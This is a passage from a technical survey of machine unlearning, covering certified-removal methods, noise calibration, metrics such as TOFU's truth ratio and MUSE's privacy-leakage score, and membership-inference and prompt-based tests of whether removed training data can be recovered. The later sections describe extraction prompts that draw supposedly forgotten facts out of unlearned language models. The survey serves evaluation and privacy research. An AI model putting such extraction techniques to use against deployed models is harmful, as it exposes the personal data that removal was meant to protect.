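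The noise level limits how much error removals can accumulate. The program adds up the error bounds of successive requests and retrains from scratch when the total exceeds that limit. Removing examples one by one increases the total roughly in proportion to their number, while removing m examples in a single step has a worst-case error proportional to m². In practice the program computes its bounds from the actual data, and in tests these were several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst case. Unusual examples add more to the total. On handwritten 3s and 8s, oddly shaped digits affected the weights most and typical ones least.

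Guo and colleagues also applied the method to the last layer of larger networks. They trained linear classifiers on a million photographs of scenes, using features from an image network that had been trained on public data. The classifiers could support more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 if their accuracy was allowed to fall from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining the classifiers. The certificate does not cover the image network's own training examples.

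If the feature network also uses private data, the developer can train it with differential privacy and add the two ε values. On photographs of house numbers, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy at an ε of about 0.1, compared with 22.7% for a network trained privately throughout. Both models supported ten removals. Guo and colleagues did not extend the Newton step to networks with non-convex losses.

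Two later papers refine the method for convex problems. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) found that one Newton step can leave an error so large that the necessary noise also destroys what the model should retain, while two steps need much less noise. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves that the required number of passes over the retained data grows only logarithmically as ε or δ gets stricter. The computation depends mainly on the share of data removed and the strength of the penalty on the weights.

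### Descent-to-Delete and Langevin unlearning

Descent-to-Delete, which Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi introduced in 2021, avoids second derivatives. It starts from the trained weights, runs ordinary gradient descent on the retained data, without computing gradients on the forget set, and then adds Gaussian noise.

The proof uses two facts about strongly convex losses. First, removing a few examples moves the minimum only a short way, at most mL/(nλ) when m examples are removed, n remain, the loss has curvature of at least λ, and no example's gradient is longer than L. Second, each descent step with a suitable learning rate multiplies the remaining distance to the new minimum by a factor below 1.

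For example, suppose removing 10 examples leaves 10,000, with L = 1 and λ = 0.01. The original weights are at most 0.1 from the retrained ones, so adding noise immediately would require a standard deviation of about 0.48 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. If each descent step reduces the distance by 10%, fifty steps reduce it to about 0.0005, and the required standard deviation falls to about 0.0025. More descent steps therefore allow less noise for the same ε and δ.

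Langevin unlearning, which Chien, Wang and colleagues published in 2024, adds noise at every step of training and unlearning. After a request, noisy descent continues on the retained data, and the distribution of weights moves towards the one that noisy training without the forget set would have produced. The proof measures the gap between the distributions with Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α and is easier to follow through many noisy steps. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) converts a Rényi bound of ε into the usual terms as an (ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ) bound. At α = 24 and δ = 0.00001, this adds 0.5 to ε.

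The analysis of Langevin unlearning formally allows a non-convex loss, but it requires a known limit on how fast the gradient can change as the weights move, because that limit determines how much noise to add. Koloskova and colleagues point out that this limit is hard to compute for modern networks, so the method mostly applies to problems such as logistic regression.

### Noisy fine-tuning for any network

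Koloskova and colleagues removed this requirement by limiting the length of every update. Their main method first shrinks the original weight vector to length C₀ if it is longer. Then it repeats the following step on the retained data:

w_(t+1) = w_t − γ (clip(g_t) + λw_t) + noise

Here g_t is the gradient on a batch of retained data and γ is the learning rate. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C₁ to length C₁, and λ sets the strength of a ridge penalty. The noise on each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

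The proof imagines two runs, one from the original model and one from a retrained model. After the initial shrinking, they are at most 2C₀ apart. On a non-convex loss, ordinary descent could drive them any distance further apart, but with clipping each step adds at most 2γC₁. Over T steps without the penalty, the noise therefore has to cover a total distance of 2C₀ + 2γC₁T. Each step's noise covers an equal share, which leads to

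σ² = [9 log(1/δ) / (ε²T)] · (C₀ + C₁γT)²

Once this noisy phase is complete, the operator can fine-tune normally on the retained data without weakening the certificate.

The method never uses the forget set after training. Koloskova and colleagues mention gradient ascent only as a heuristic some people add to fine-tuning, and note that the combination has no certifiable guarantee.

A second version shortens the whole weight vector instead of the gradient at every step. Each step leaves ε unchanged and multiplies δ by a factor below 1, so the number of steps needed grows only with log(1/δ).

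### How much noise this takes

Suppose ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and T = 1,000, without the penalty on the weights. If the learning rate is γ = C₀/(C₁T), then C₁γT equals C₀ and the formula becomes

σ² = 36 · 11.5 · C₀² / 1,000 ≈ 0.414 C₀²

so σ is about 0.64C₀ for every weight at every step.

C₀ is the maximum length of the entire weight vector, so this noise is much larger than the weights themselves. If a network with 20,000 weights reaches that maximum, a typical weight is about 0.007C₀, and one step adds noise about 90 times larger to it. For a model with seven billion weights, the ratio is about 54,000, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights.

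Taking more steps does not solve the problem. At this learning rate, the noise per step shrinks as 1/√T, but adding up T independent steps multiplies it by √T, so each weight accumulates noise of about 20C₀ whatever T is. That is roughly twice what output perturbation would add all at once. The 1,000 gradient steps together can move the whole weight vector by at most C₀, so the retained data have almost no influence on the weights during the noisy phase.

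The weight penalty shrinks all the weights at each step, which keeps the noise from building up but also erases useful information. In one CIFAR-10 run, Koloskova and colleagues used γ = 0.01 and λ = 50, which halves the weights at every step. After 30 steps, only about a billionth of each original weight would be left. Accuracy dropped to almost zero, but after about one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning it overtook that of a model retrained from scratch. The researchers conclude that the noisy phase preserves some useful information. Because so little of the original weights would remain, the noise may instead happen to be a better starting point than the usual random weights.

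### Measured accuracy

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on a network with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and one with about 20,000 for CIFAR-10 photographs. They removed a random 10% of the training data with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noisy phase took fewer than 100 steps, and most of the computation went into the ordinary fine-tuning that followed. The table shows how many epochs each method needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

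| Accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Clipped gradients | Clipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving was at most half the computation, and it fell to about a fifth at 50% accuracy, which is already low for this dataset. The paper acknowledges that retraining may still be the better choice when enough computation is available.

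Accuracy was much higher when the researchers unlearned only the last part of a network. They took ResNet-18, an image classifier already trained on public photographs, froze its weights and replaced its final layer with a small three-layer network. The certificate covers the whole model because the frozen layers were not trained on the forget set. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 85% accuracy in nine epochs, about 10% sooner than retraining the small network. On the harder CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. Differentially private training stayed below 20% on CIFAR-100, even with a far weaker guarantee (ε = 50), because its guarantee had to cover the whole forget set at once.

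### Noise in one block at a time

In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) tried noisy fine-tuning on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

Dolgova and Stich give a general reason to doubt that noisy fine-tuning can guarantee good accuracy and also be much faster than retraining. The proof for the method holds for any two starting points within the length limit, including completely random weights. If the method reliably turned the original model into an accurate unlearned one in T steps, it would have to produce nearly the same distribution of results from random weights, so T steps would also be enough to train a good model from scratch. They describe this as a tension and not a strict impossibility,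 because the argument assumes that a slightly weaker performance guarantee takes about as long to reach.

The first of two changes is to divide the weights into blocks, or more precisely perpendicular sets of directions, and run noisy fine-tuning on one block at a time while freezing the others. Each weight still gets as much noise, but the noise disrupts the model less at any moment. The Rényi bounds for the blocks add up to the bound for the whole procedure.

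The second change replaces the length limit with an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained models. The researchers trained ten pairs of models with matching random seeds, one model in each pair on the original data and the other with the chosen examples replaced, and used a cautiously high value of the measured distance as the estimate. The certificate holds only if this estimate is large enough. Making the estimate can take more training than retraining once, so it saves computation only if the operator can reuse it for many similar requests.

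With four blocks and ε = 50, ViT-Tiny's accuracy fell to about 42% during the noisy phase and then recovered to 89.9%. When the researchers removed a whole class of digits from a network with 4.36 million weights, the block method reached 88.1% test accuracy at ε = 75, compared with 14.2% for noisy fine-tuning without blocks and 89.3% for retraining.

These values of ε are too large to provide meaningful protection. Even ε = 30, the smallest that Dolgova and Stich report for ViT-Tiny, allows an outcome to be ten trillion times more likely than under the reference procedure. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they used an ε of 165,000. The models passed a membership inference test, which predicts whether an example was in the training data, but that result is separate from the certificate.

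Koloskova and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, with 20,000 weights, is the largest network in these papers that has a bound near ε = 1, a reported accuracy, and unlearning applied to every weight. ResNet-18 is larger, but its certificate at ε = 1 depended on freezing everything except the new final layers. Guo and colleagues likewise certified removal from a linear classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, but not from RoBERTa itself. None of these papers certifies the removal of training data from a language model's own weights.

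### Fitting the noise to the retained data

An operator can also reduce noise by calibrating it to the data being retained. Differential privacy has to hide the difference between any two neighbouring datasets, so its noise must be enough for the worst possible pair. Unlearning and retraining, however, always share the same retained data. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) therefore sets the noise by retain sensitivity, the most that adding any permitted forget set to this particular retain set could change the result.

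The median shows the difference. Suppose a dataset holds numbers between 0 and 1, and someone may ask to remove two of them. In the worst case, 51 of the retained numbers are 0 and 50 are 1. Adding two more ones moves the median from 0 to 1, so noise based on the worst case must be large enough to cover a change of 1. If the 101 retained numbers are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, adding two numbers moves the median by at most 0.01, so a hundredth of the noise is enough.

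For strongly convex models, the usual analysis relies only on the curvature λ that the weight penalty guarantees, but the retained data may produce a larger curvature λ_R. Using λ_R instead multiplies the bound on how far removal moves the minimum by λ/λ_R, and the noise required after a Newton step by (λ/λ_R)³. If λ_R is ten times λ, the Newton step requires a thousandth of the noise.

Heinzler and colleagues tested this noise on handwritten digits compressed to between 15 and 50 dimensions. Models with the noise were nearly as accurate as retrained ones, while models with worst-case noise and a weak penalty did little better than random guessing. The method needs access to the retained data, and the researchers leave efficient estimates for large modern models to future work. Because the noise level now depends on the retained records, the certificate also does not protect those records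 from an observer.

### Repeated requests

A company that receives deletion requests every week needs a certificate that still holds after many updates. The usual standard compares the current model with one retrained without any of the data removed so far. The gap the method must cover grows with each request, so the method needs more noise or more computation.

For requests from unrelated people, Benarroch and colleagues propose comparing the model instead with the one that the same sequence of training and deletions would have produced if the data of the person now requesting removal had never been present. Earlier deletions affect both models, so they do not count again. For smooth, strongly convex losses, they prove that noisy descent with a fixed number of steps per request keeps the loss of performance bounded, however many requests arrive.

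Each person gets a separate certificate, and these do not combine into one guarantee relative to full retraining. The comparison also fails if one request triggers another. If all the employees of a firm withdraw together, the operator must treat them as a single group, because without one person's data the others might never have asked. Requests also must not depend on what earlier versions of the model revealed. Benarroch and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression for handwritten characters, with each deletion removing all of one writer's samples. It needed fewer corrective steps than existing methods for repeated requests.

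### Testing a claimed ε

A theorem gives an upper limit on ε, and an attack can give a lower limit. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* repeatedly trains a model on a random half of a pool of candidate examples, unlearns that half, and guesses from the resulting model which examples were in it. If the guesses are right often enough, the true ε must exceed a certain value, which the paper calculates with 95% confidence for δ = 0.

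For a small CIFAR-100 classifier, ascent followed by fine-tuning on the retained data had an ε of at least 79.5 when the removed images were chosen at random. Fine-tuning without ascent had an ε of at least 81.5, so ascent made almost no difference. Unlearning would have looked much more successful if judged by accuracy, because the model classified 59% of the forgotten images correctly, only about five percentage points above its accuracy on new images.

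On text from Shakespeare's plays, ascent lowered the audited value to 0.17, from 16.06 for fine-tuning alone. The attack therefore produced little evidence of the removed text, but this does not establish that ε is small. On CIFAR-100, the audit also returned values near zero for Koloskova and colleagues' clipped-weight method, even when the auditors set its permitted ε as high as 100,000.

The highest value, 142.5, came from a method with a published certificate. The method takes a Newton-style step and adds noise, and its proof assumes a convex loss. The auditors used it on a network with a non-convex loss, so the proof did not apply, but the procedure ran without any sign of a problem.

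## Measuring the distance from a retrained model

Without a certificate, the operator can only estimate how far an unlearned model is from a retrained one by running both and comparing them. These comparisons can show that the models differ but can't prove that they are the same, and each measurement misses certain mistakes.

### Getting a reference

If the forget set was added during fine-tuning, a tester can retrain with little compute, as TOFU and MUSE do. If it was part of the pretraining data, the tester can instead train two copies of a smaller model, one with the forget set and one without, and apply the unlearning method to the first. The result may not hold for the full-sized model, since gradient ascent affected small and large models differently in Jang and colleagues' experiments.

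The remaining option is a stand-in, which the tester should describe along with the results. The new documents that Yao, Chien and colleagues used for Yi-6B give a target for the average loss, but not for any particular answer. Another candidate is a model never trained on the subject. Maini and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B before any fine-tuning on TOFU. A statistical test comparing its answers with the retrained model's gave a p-value of 0.003 on the 400 questions in the largest forget set and 0.03 on the 200-question set. They count both as matches, although both p-values are below the paper's own threshold of 0.05. Unlike the untouched model, the retrained model had learned from TOFU's other authors how the answers are usually written. A good stand-in therefore needs to have been trained on the retained data but never on the forget set.

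Retraining more than once also helps, because differences smaller than the one between two retrained models can be ignored. Maini and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on 90, 95 and 99% of TOFU, using questions that neither model in a pair had seen, and got p-values from 0.77 to 0.99.

Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and count any failure to reproduce the right answer as forgetting. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on such a test.

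### Truth ratio and forget quality

TOFU's main measure starts from the truth ratio, which for a question q is

truth ratio = [average of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/length)] / P(paraphrased right answer | q)^(1/length)

Length is the number of tokens, so each term is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. One question is which genre an invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is the same sentence with romance as the genre. GPT-4 wrote five wrong answers for each question. It also paraphrased the right one, because fine-tuning makes the exact training wording unusually likely.

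If the wrong answers score 0.10 on average and the right one scores 0.40, the truth ratio is 0.25, and the model scores the right answer well above the wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means the scores are equal. The target is the retrained model's ratio, which need not be 1, since some right answers are easy to guess.

Forget quality compares the two models' truth ratios over the whole forget set with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any cut-off, the tester finds the share of each model's truth ratios that lie below it. The test statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares at any cut-off. When both models answer the same n questions, the formula in the paper's appendix reduces to

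p = 2 exp(−nD²)

Suppose the forget set has 40 questions. The unlearned model has 22 truth ratios below 0.6 and the retrained model has 14, and no other cut-off gives a larger difference. Then D is 8/40, or 0.2, and p = 2 exp(−1.6) = 0.40. This is far above 0.05, so the unlearned model passes. With 400 questions and the same D, p would be 2 exp(−16), or about 0.0000002, and the model would fail.

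The table extends this calculation to TOFU's three forget sets. The last two columns show the p-values that Maini and colleagues report for the original model, before any unlearning, and the values of D that the formula implies.

| Questions | p if D = 0.2 | Largest D that passes | p for the original model | Implied D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.41 |
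| 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.33 |

The original model's p-value falls by fifteen orders of magnitude from the smallest set to the largest, even though its distance from the retrained model shrinks slightly. This happens because the p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference. On 40 questions, a method that reduced the distance by only a third, from 0.45 to 0.30, would pass. Those 40 questions also provide less evidence than the formula assumes, because it treats them as independent and they concern just two authors. A tester should therefore report D and n beside the p-value.

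Some papers report forget quality as a p-value and others as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0.40 in one paper is equivalent to −0.4 in another. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that the result also depends heavily on whether the tester uses the original wording of the right answer or a paraphrase.

Forget quality can fail to detect a ruined model. A model that produces gibberish may give right and wrong answers similar, very low probabilities, and Maini and colleagues warn that its truth ratios can then resemble the retrained model's. This doesn't always happen. A model with random weights failed their test on 400 questions with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. They pair forget quality with a measure of the model's usefulness to catch such cases.

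The test also pools all the questions. If an unlearned model retained everything about one author but unlearning had overcorrected on another, the two errors could cancel in the pooled distribution. KLoM avoids this by comparing models on each example separately, but it needs many models.

### How much a clean test rules out

Many testers ask questions about the removed data and count the leaks, which are answers containing removed information that a retrained model would not have given. If the true leak rate is r, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent questions is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for r gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n on the leak rate when a test finds no leaks.

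If a tester finds no leaks in 40 questions, the upper limit on the leak rate is therefore about 7.5% (7.2% by the exact formula). With no leaks in 1,000 questions, the limit is about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 such questions would leak about 300 times. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 questions without a leak.

These limits apply only to questions like the ones in the test, so a sample of polite, direct questions gives no limit for a user who is trying to extract the data. A thousand rewordings of one question also can't be counted as a thousand independent questions.

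### MUSE's privacy-leakage score

Even if the model never outputs a forgotten text, someone may be able to tell that the text was in the training data. Membership inference attacks try to do this, usually by measuring how well the model predicts each text. A tester can run an attack on forgotten texts and on comparable texts that were never in the training data. Testers usually report the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random forgotten text as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

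Yoon and colleagues describe MUSE's privacy-leakage score as a comparison of the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's. The retrained model's AUC matters as a reference because it may not be exactly 0.5. For example, one set of news articles may be easier to predict than another just because of its subjects.

An AUC above the retrained model's means the model still predicts the forgotten texts unusually well. The AUC can also be too low, because ascent has made the texts unusually hard to predict, and this too reveals that the model was trained on them. An attacker who knows this can reverse the ranking, which turns an AUC of 0.1 into 0.9. Yoon and colleagues note that when MUSE scores a model on reproducing the texts and answering questions about them, it treats lower as better without comparing distributions, so it doesn't penalize scores that are too low.

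The AUC comes from one ranking of all the texts, so it can hide a few badly exposed ones. It can also change easily. *OpenUnlearning* cites a case in which the privacy-leakage score first indicated success, then reversed after a change to the model that added no information about the forget set.

### Tuning the attack to each example

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, showed how much an average-case attack can miss. Such an attack applies one rule to every example, but some images are easy to classify without having been in the training data, and others are not. Their stronger attack, U-LiRA, builds a separate rule for each example:

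1. Train many models with the example and unlearn it. Train many others without it.
2. For each model, record the probability p it gives to the correct label, rescaled as log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit one normal curve to the scores from the unlearned models and another to the scores from the models that never had the example.
4. Compute the same score for the model under test. The estimated probability that it once had the example is the height of the first curve at that score, divided by the combined height of both curves.

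Suppose models never trained on a particular image give it an average score of 5, which is over 99% confidence in the right label. Models that have unlearned the image give it an average score of 2, or 88% confidence, and the scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the model under test gives the image a score of 2.5, or 92% confidence, U-LiRA calculates a 95% probability that the model unlearned it, even though that score would be unremarkable among the scores of all images.

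To test the attack, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. They applied each unlearning method to 40 forget sets per classifier, each with 200 images from one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these models to build the attack, with 128 models on each side for every image, and the other half as targets.

Before unlearning, the average-case attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the two best unlearning methods, the average-case attack's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. If the average-case attack beat guessing by five points, for example, U-LiRA would beat guessing by 10 to 15. Judged by the average-case attack alone, unlearning would look close to success. That attack did worse even though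 the researchers had trained it on labelled outputs from the model it attacked.

The unlearning methods ranked in a similar order under both attacks, so the attack that needs less compute is still useful for choosing between methods, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the chosen method protects people.

Every method also left some forgotten images easier to identify than before. After descent-ascent, U-LiRA also became more successful on nearly 70% of the retained images in the tested class, perhaps because the extra training on the retain set made the model overfit them. People who never asked for removal may therefore lose some privacy when others ask, and a test confined to the forget set would not detect this loss.

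Hayes and colleagues repeated the experiment on Google's language model PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses, along with 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts and 100 false or hostile answers, then tried to unlearn one of the last three groups. Both plain gradient ascent and further training on the retained data failed the U-LiRA test. With further training, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for the private facts and the false or hostile answers. The random strings were hardest to detect after two epochs, but by the tenth they were as easy to identify as before unlearning.

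They then tried to give every random string its own stopping point. At each step of ascent, they left out any string whose log-probability had fallen to its average in models that were never trained on it. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. The probabilities of many strings kept falling after the researchers left them out, probably because the model was learning to assign a high loss to random strings in general.

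U-LiRA assumes that scores are normally distributed, so it can fail when a method produces scores whose distribution has two peaks. It also considers only the probability of the correct answer, so it can miss information in the model that doesn't affect that probability.

### The NeurIPS 2023 competition

The largest public test of unlearning methods ran from September to November 2023 as part of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Entrants received a network that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces, and had to remove some of those people's data from it. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,121 teams took part. The organisers stopped any method that took longer than about a fifth of the time retraining takes.

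They judged forgetting by comparing 512 unlearned networks with 512 retrained ones on each forgotten face. For every face, they tried many simple rules for telling the two groups apart and kept the most successful. Its two error rates give an estimate of ε:

ε = the larger of log[(1 − δ − FPR)/FNR] and log[(1 − δ − FNR)/FPR]

FPR and FNR are the rates of false positives and false negatives. If both rates are 10% for the best rule and δ is close to zero, ε is log 9, or about 2.2. If both rates are 45%, ε is only 0.2. The points for a face halved with every additional 0.5 of ε, so an ε of 2.2 earned a sixteenth of the points for an ε below 0.5. The organisers averaged the points over all the faces, then reduced the average if the network had lost accuracy on retained or new faces.

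In a later analysis with 1,024 networks per group, several leading entries beat the established methods, including descent-ascent. Many of these entries first damaged the network, for example by resetting some layers or adding noise to the weights, and then repaired it by training on the retain set. The entry with the best forgetting score deleted 99% of the weights and lost a lot of accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the competition entries because their developers, unlike those of the older methods, had worked to improve this score.

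The analysis also tested the most common shortcut, comparing the accuracy of the unlearned and retrained networks on the forget set. Retrained networks classified 85.6% of the forgotten faces correctly, compared with 93.6% for networks given ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. A gap that large makes the failure easy to spot. But methods with similar accuracy gaps often had very different forgetting scores, because average accuracy can match even when individual predictions differ.

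This kind of evaluation takes far more computation than the removal itself. The competition needed 512 retrained networks, and running an entry 512 times at the time limit would take about as much computation as training another 100. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the evaluation for every request would defeat the purpose of approximate unlearning. A single evaluation could cover many requests only if the method worked equally well on new forget sets, but some leading entries lost their advantage on a second dataset, of handwritten characters. For large language models, Maini and colleagues consider training hundreds of copies infeasible, so TOFU compares one unlearned model with one retrained model.

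### Testing near the forgotten examples

All these tests use the forgotten examples themselves, or paraphrases of them. *The Unseen Threat* examined what happens when someone changes a forgotten image so slightly that a person would not notice. It defines residual knowledge as a ratio:

residual knowledge = P(unlearned model is right on a changed image) / P(retrained model is right on a changed image)

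The probabilities are over random changes within a set distance of the original image, and the score for a forget set is the average over its images. A value above 1 means that the unlearned model still recognises altered versions of a forgotten image better than the retrained model does.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers removed half the images in one class. With a perturbation size of about 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten images still showed residual knowledge. Fine-tuning on the retain set left the ratio nearly as high as in the original model. Descent-ascent reduced it, but not as reliably as the paper's own method, which applies the ascent steps to slightly altered copies of the forgotten images. These last two methods scored almost the same on standard measures, with average gaps from a retrained model of 2.71 and 2.65 percentage points across four accuracy and membership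 scores.

Plain ascent had the opposite problem. Its ratio was below 1 even on unchanged images, because it made the model misclassify 61% of the forget set, compared with 9% for a retrained model. The model was also less accurate than the retrained one on new images (86% versus 93%).

The 7% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for a second retrained model, because two models trained independently on the same data will disagree on some altered images by chance. The ratio is exactly 1 only when the tester compares a retrained model with itself. Averaging can also hide errors, since ratios of 0.5 on one image and 1.5 on another average to a perfect score of 1.

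*The Unseen Threat* also proves that certified models can disagree on altered images, and calls such disagreement inevitable. However, the probability in the proof is at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), or about 0.003% for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, so the measurements are better evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is. The measurements cover only image classifiers, and the paper leaves an equivalent test for generated text to future work.

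### Comparing the metrics themselves

*OpenUnlearning* tested twelve metrics on two groups of small language models. The researchers trained 30 models on the facts in TOFU's largest forget set, presented in various formats, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. They measured how well each metric separated the two groups, again as an AUC, and called this faithfulness.

They then checked, on about 400 unlearned models, whether each metric's favourable result held under two changes. The first was storing the weights at lower precision, and the second was briefly training the model on the forget set again to see whether the score returned faster than in a retrained model. They called the result robustness and combined it with faithfulness using a harmonic mean.

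| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Four membership inference tests | 0.81–0.93 | 0.48–0.57 | 0.61–0.71 |

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model needs before it completes the rest exactly. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens that the model's top guess gets right, like Jang and colleagues' memorisation accuracy. Both depend on exact wording, so they can fail to detect that a model still knows a fact when it can no longer reproduce the sentence. Word overlap shares this problem and can also suggest that a model knows a fact when it doesn't, as the retrained model's score on MUSE's news questions showed.

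The truth ratio was best at distinguishing models that had learned the facts from models that had not. Judging an unlearned model is harder because it may have lost only part of the information, or the information may still be there but hard to retrieve. The robustness scores are also harder to interpret than the faithfulness scores. A membership test could correctly find little trace of the data in a model's present outputs and still get a low score because brief training brought the trace back. The low score would then be partly due to the unlearning method.

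The ranking may not hold for other kinds of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) similarly compared 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was the most faithful metric but was less robust than the truth ratio. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure word overlap, had the two best combined scores, although word overlap had done only moderately well in *OpenUnlearning*.

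## Checking whether removed information can be recovered

A model can pass all the tests described so far and still produce the removed information after someone rewords the question, compresses the weights or trains the model a little further. If it does, unlearning only suppressed the information, making it unlikely to appear in the output but leaving it in the weights. A recovery test applies one of these changes and checks whether the model produces the information.

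The retrained model should go through the same change, because a leading question can draw a lucky guess from a model that never saw the data. So should the original model, since the change may damage it too. A tester can then calculate

recovered share = (U − R) / (O − R)

where U, R and O are the scores of the unlearned, retrained and original models after the change. A share of 0 means that the unlearned model does no better than the retrained one, and a share of 1 means that it does as well as the model before unlearning.

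### Changed prompts

The mildest test is to paraphrase the questions. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) did this with a model unlearned by the paper's own method, and the model's answers overlapped with the correct answers about as much as a retrained model's did.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts could extract answers that a model had been trained to forget. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on all of TOFU, then used four methods separately to remove two of the invented authors. For each of the 40 questions about these authors, a second language model wrote prompts in eight styles and rewrote the ones that failed. A third model scored every reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

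| Method | Forget quality | Recovery, all styles (%) | Multiple-choice prompts (%) | Text-completion prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 50.0 | 77.5 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 45.0 | 75.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 70.0 | 95.0 |

SimNPO's forget quality is almost the highest possible, but with only 40 questions this is weak evidence that the information was removed. Prompting still recovered the information in 75% of attempts, compared with 87.5% without unlearning.

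The researchers also tried two methods that leave the weights unchanged and steer the model through its input. They excluded both from the recovery test because forget quality had fallen below 0.01 on the largest forget set. They did not test plain gradient ascent.

The threshold of 0.2 is low, and the judge makes mistakes on both sides of it. One of the researchers read ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the automatic decision on seven. In two of the three disagreements, the judge reported a leak when the reply was wrong. In the third, the reply gave the right answer but scored 0.190.

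Moving the threshold would have raised the number of replies sorted correctly from seven of the ten to eight at most. One reply named two incorrect occupations for an author's parents and scored 0.739, while another repeated the training text word for word and scored 0.412. The human reader found six leaks and the judge found seven, so the judge's errors partly cancelled. The researchers picked the ten replies to cover different methods and scores, so the audit does not give an error rate for all 1,280 replies. Even in a random sample, agreement on seven of ten would be consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

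Gupta and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 between the judge's scores and word overlap with the right answer. This is weaker support than it looks, because a false answer in the expected sentence form also shares most of its words with the true one. Rewriting failed prompts also gives the judge more chances to err. If the judge wrongly reports a leak in 10% of attempts, five attempts will produce at least one false report 41% of the time.

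### Recovery or guesswork

No retrained model was tested on these prompts, so it is unclear how many of the recoveries were guesses. The paper's main example is the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The unlearned model correctly answered Kuwait City, but a model trained without any information about him could have inferred that from his surname. Another question is about an author's gender, which is also easy to guess from a name.

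The recovered share depends heavily on the missing number, a retrained model's score on the same prompts. With SimNPO at 74.7%, the share would be 85% if the retrained model scored 0%, 73% if it scored 40%, and 27% if it scored 70%.

The 87.5% is also hard to interpret because Gupta and colleagues attribute it to an "unprotected base model" that they do not define. They probably mean the model fine-tuned on TOFU, before unlearning, but they also use "base" for Llama-3.2-3B as Meta released it. If the released model scored 87.5% without having seen TOFU's fictitious authors, the test would mostly be measuring guesswork and the judge's errors.

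Guessing cannot explain all of the leaked answers. One unlearned model reproduced a whole sentence from the training text about how an author's parents had shaped his style, and a model trained without that text would be very unlikely to produce it. The questions that leaked most also differed between methods, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.29. If only easily guessed questions had leaked, they should have been the same ones for every method, although noise in the judge's scores would also lower the correlations. The study therefore shows that some of the text survived unlearning, but not how much.

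*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test and reported much lower figures. It counted only the complete answer or a very close paraphrase, using 400 TOFU questions on a model with one billion weights. Plain questions recovered 0 to 5% of the answers, depending on the unlearning method, and prompts designed to extract them recovered 8 to 60%. For RMU, the extraction prompts recovered 16.5%, compared with 84.3% in Gupta and colleagues' study. The studies also used different models and prompts, so the stricter judge may explain only part of the gap. Rybak and colleagues did not test a retrained model either.

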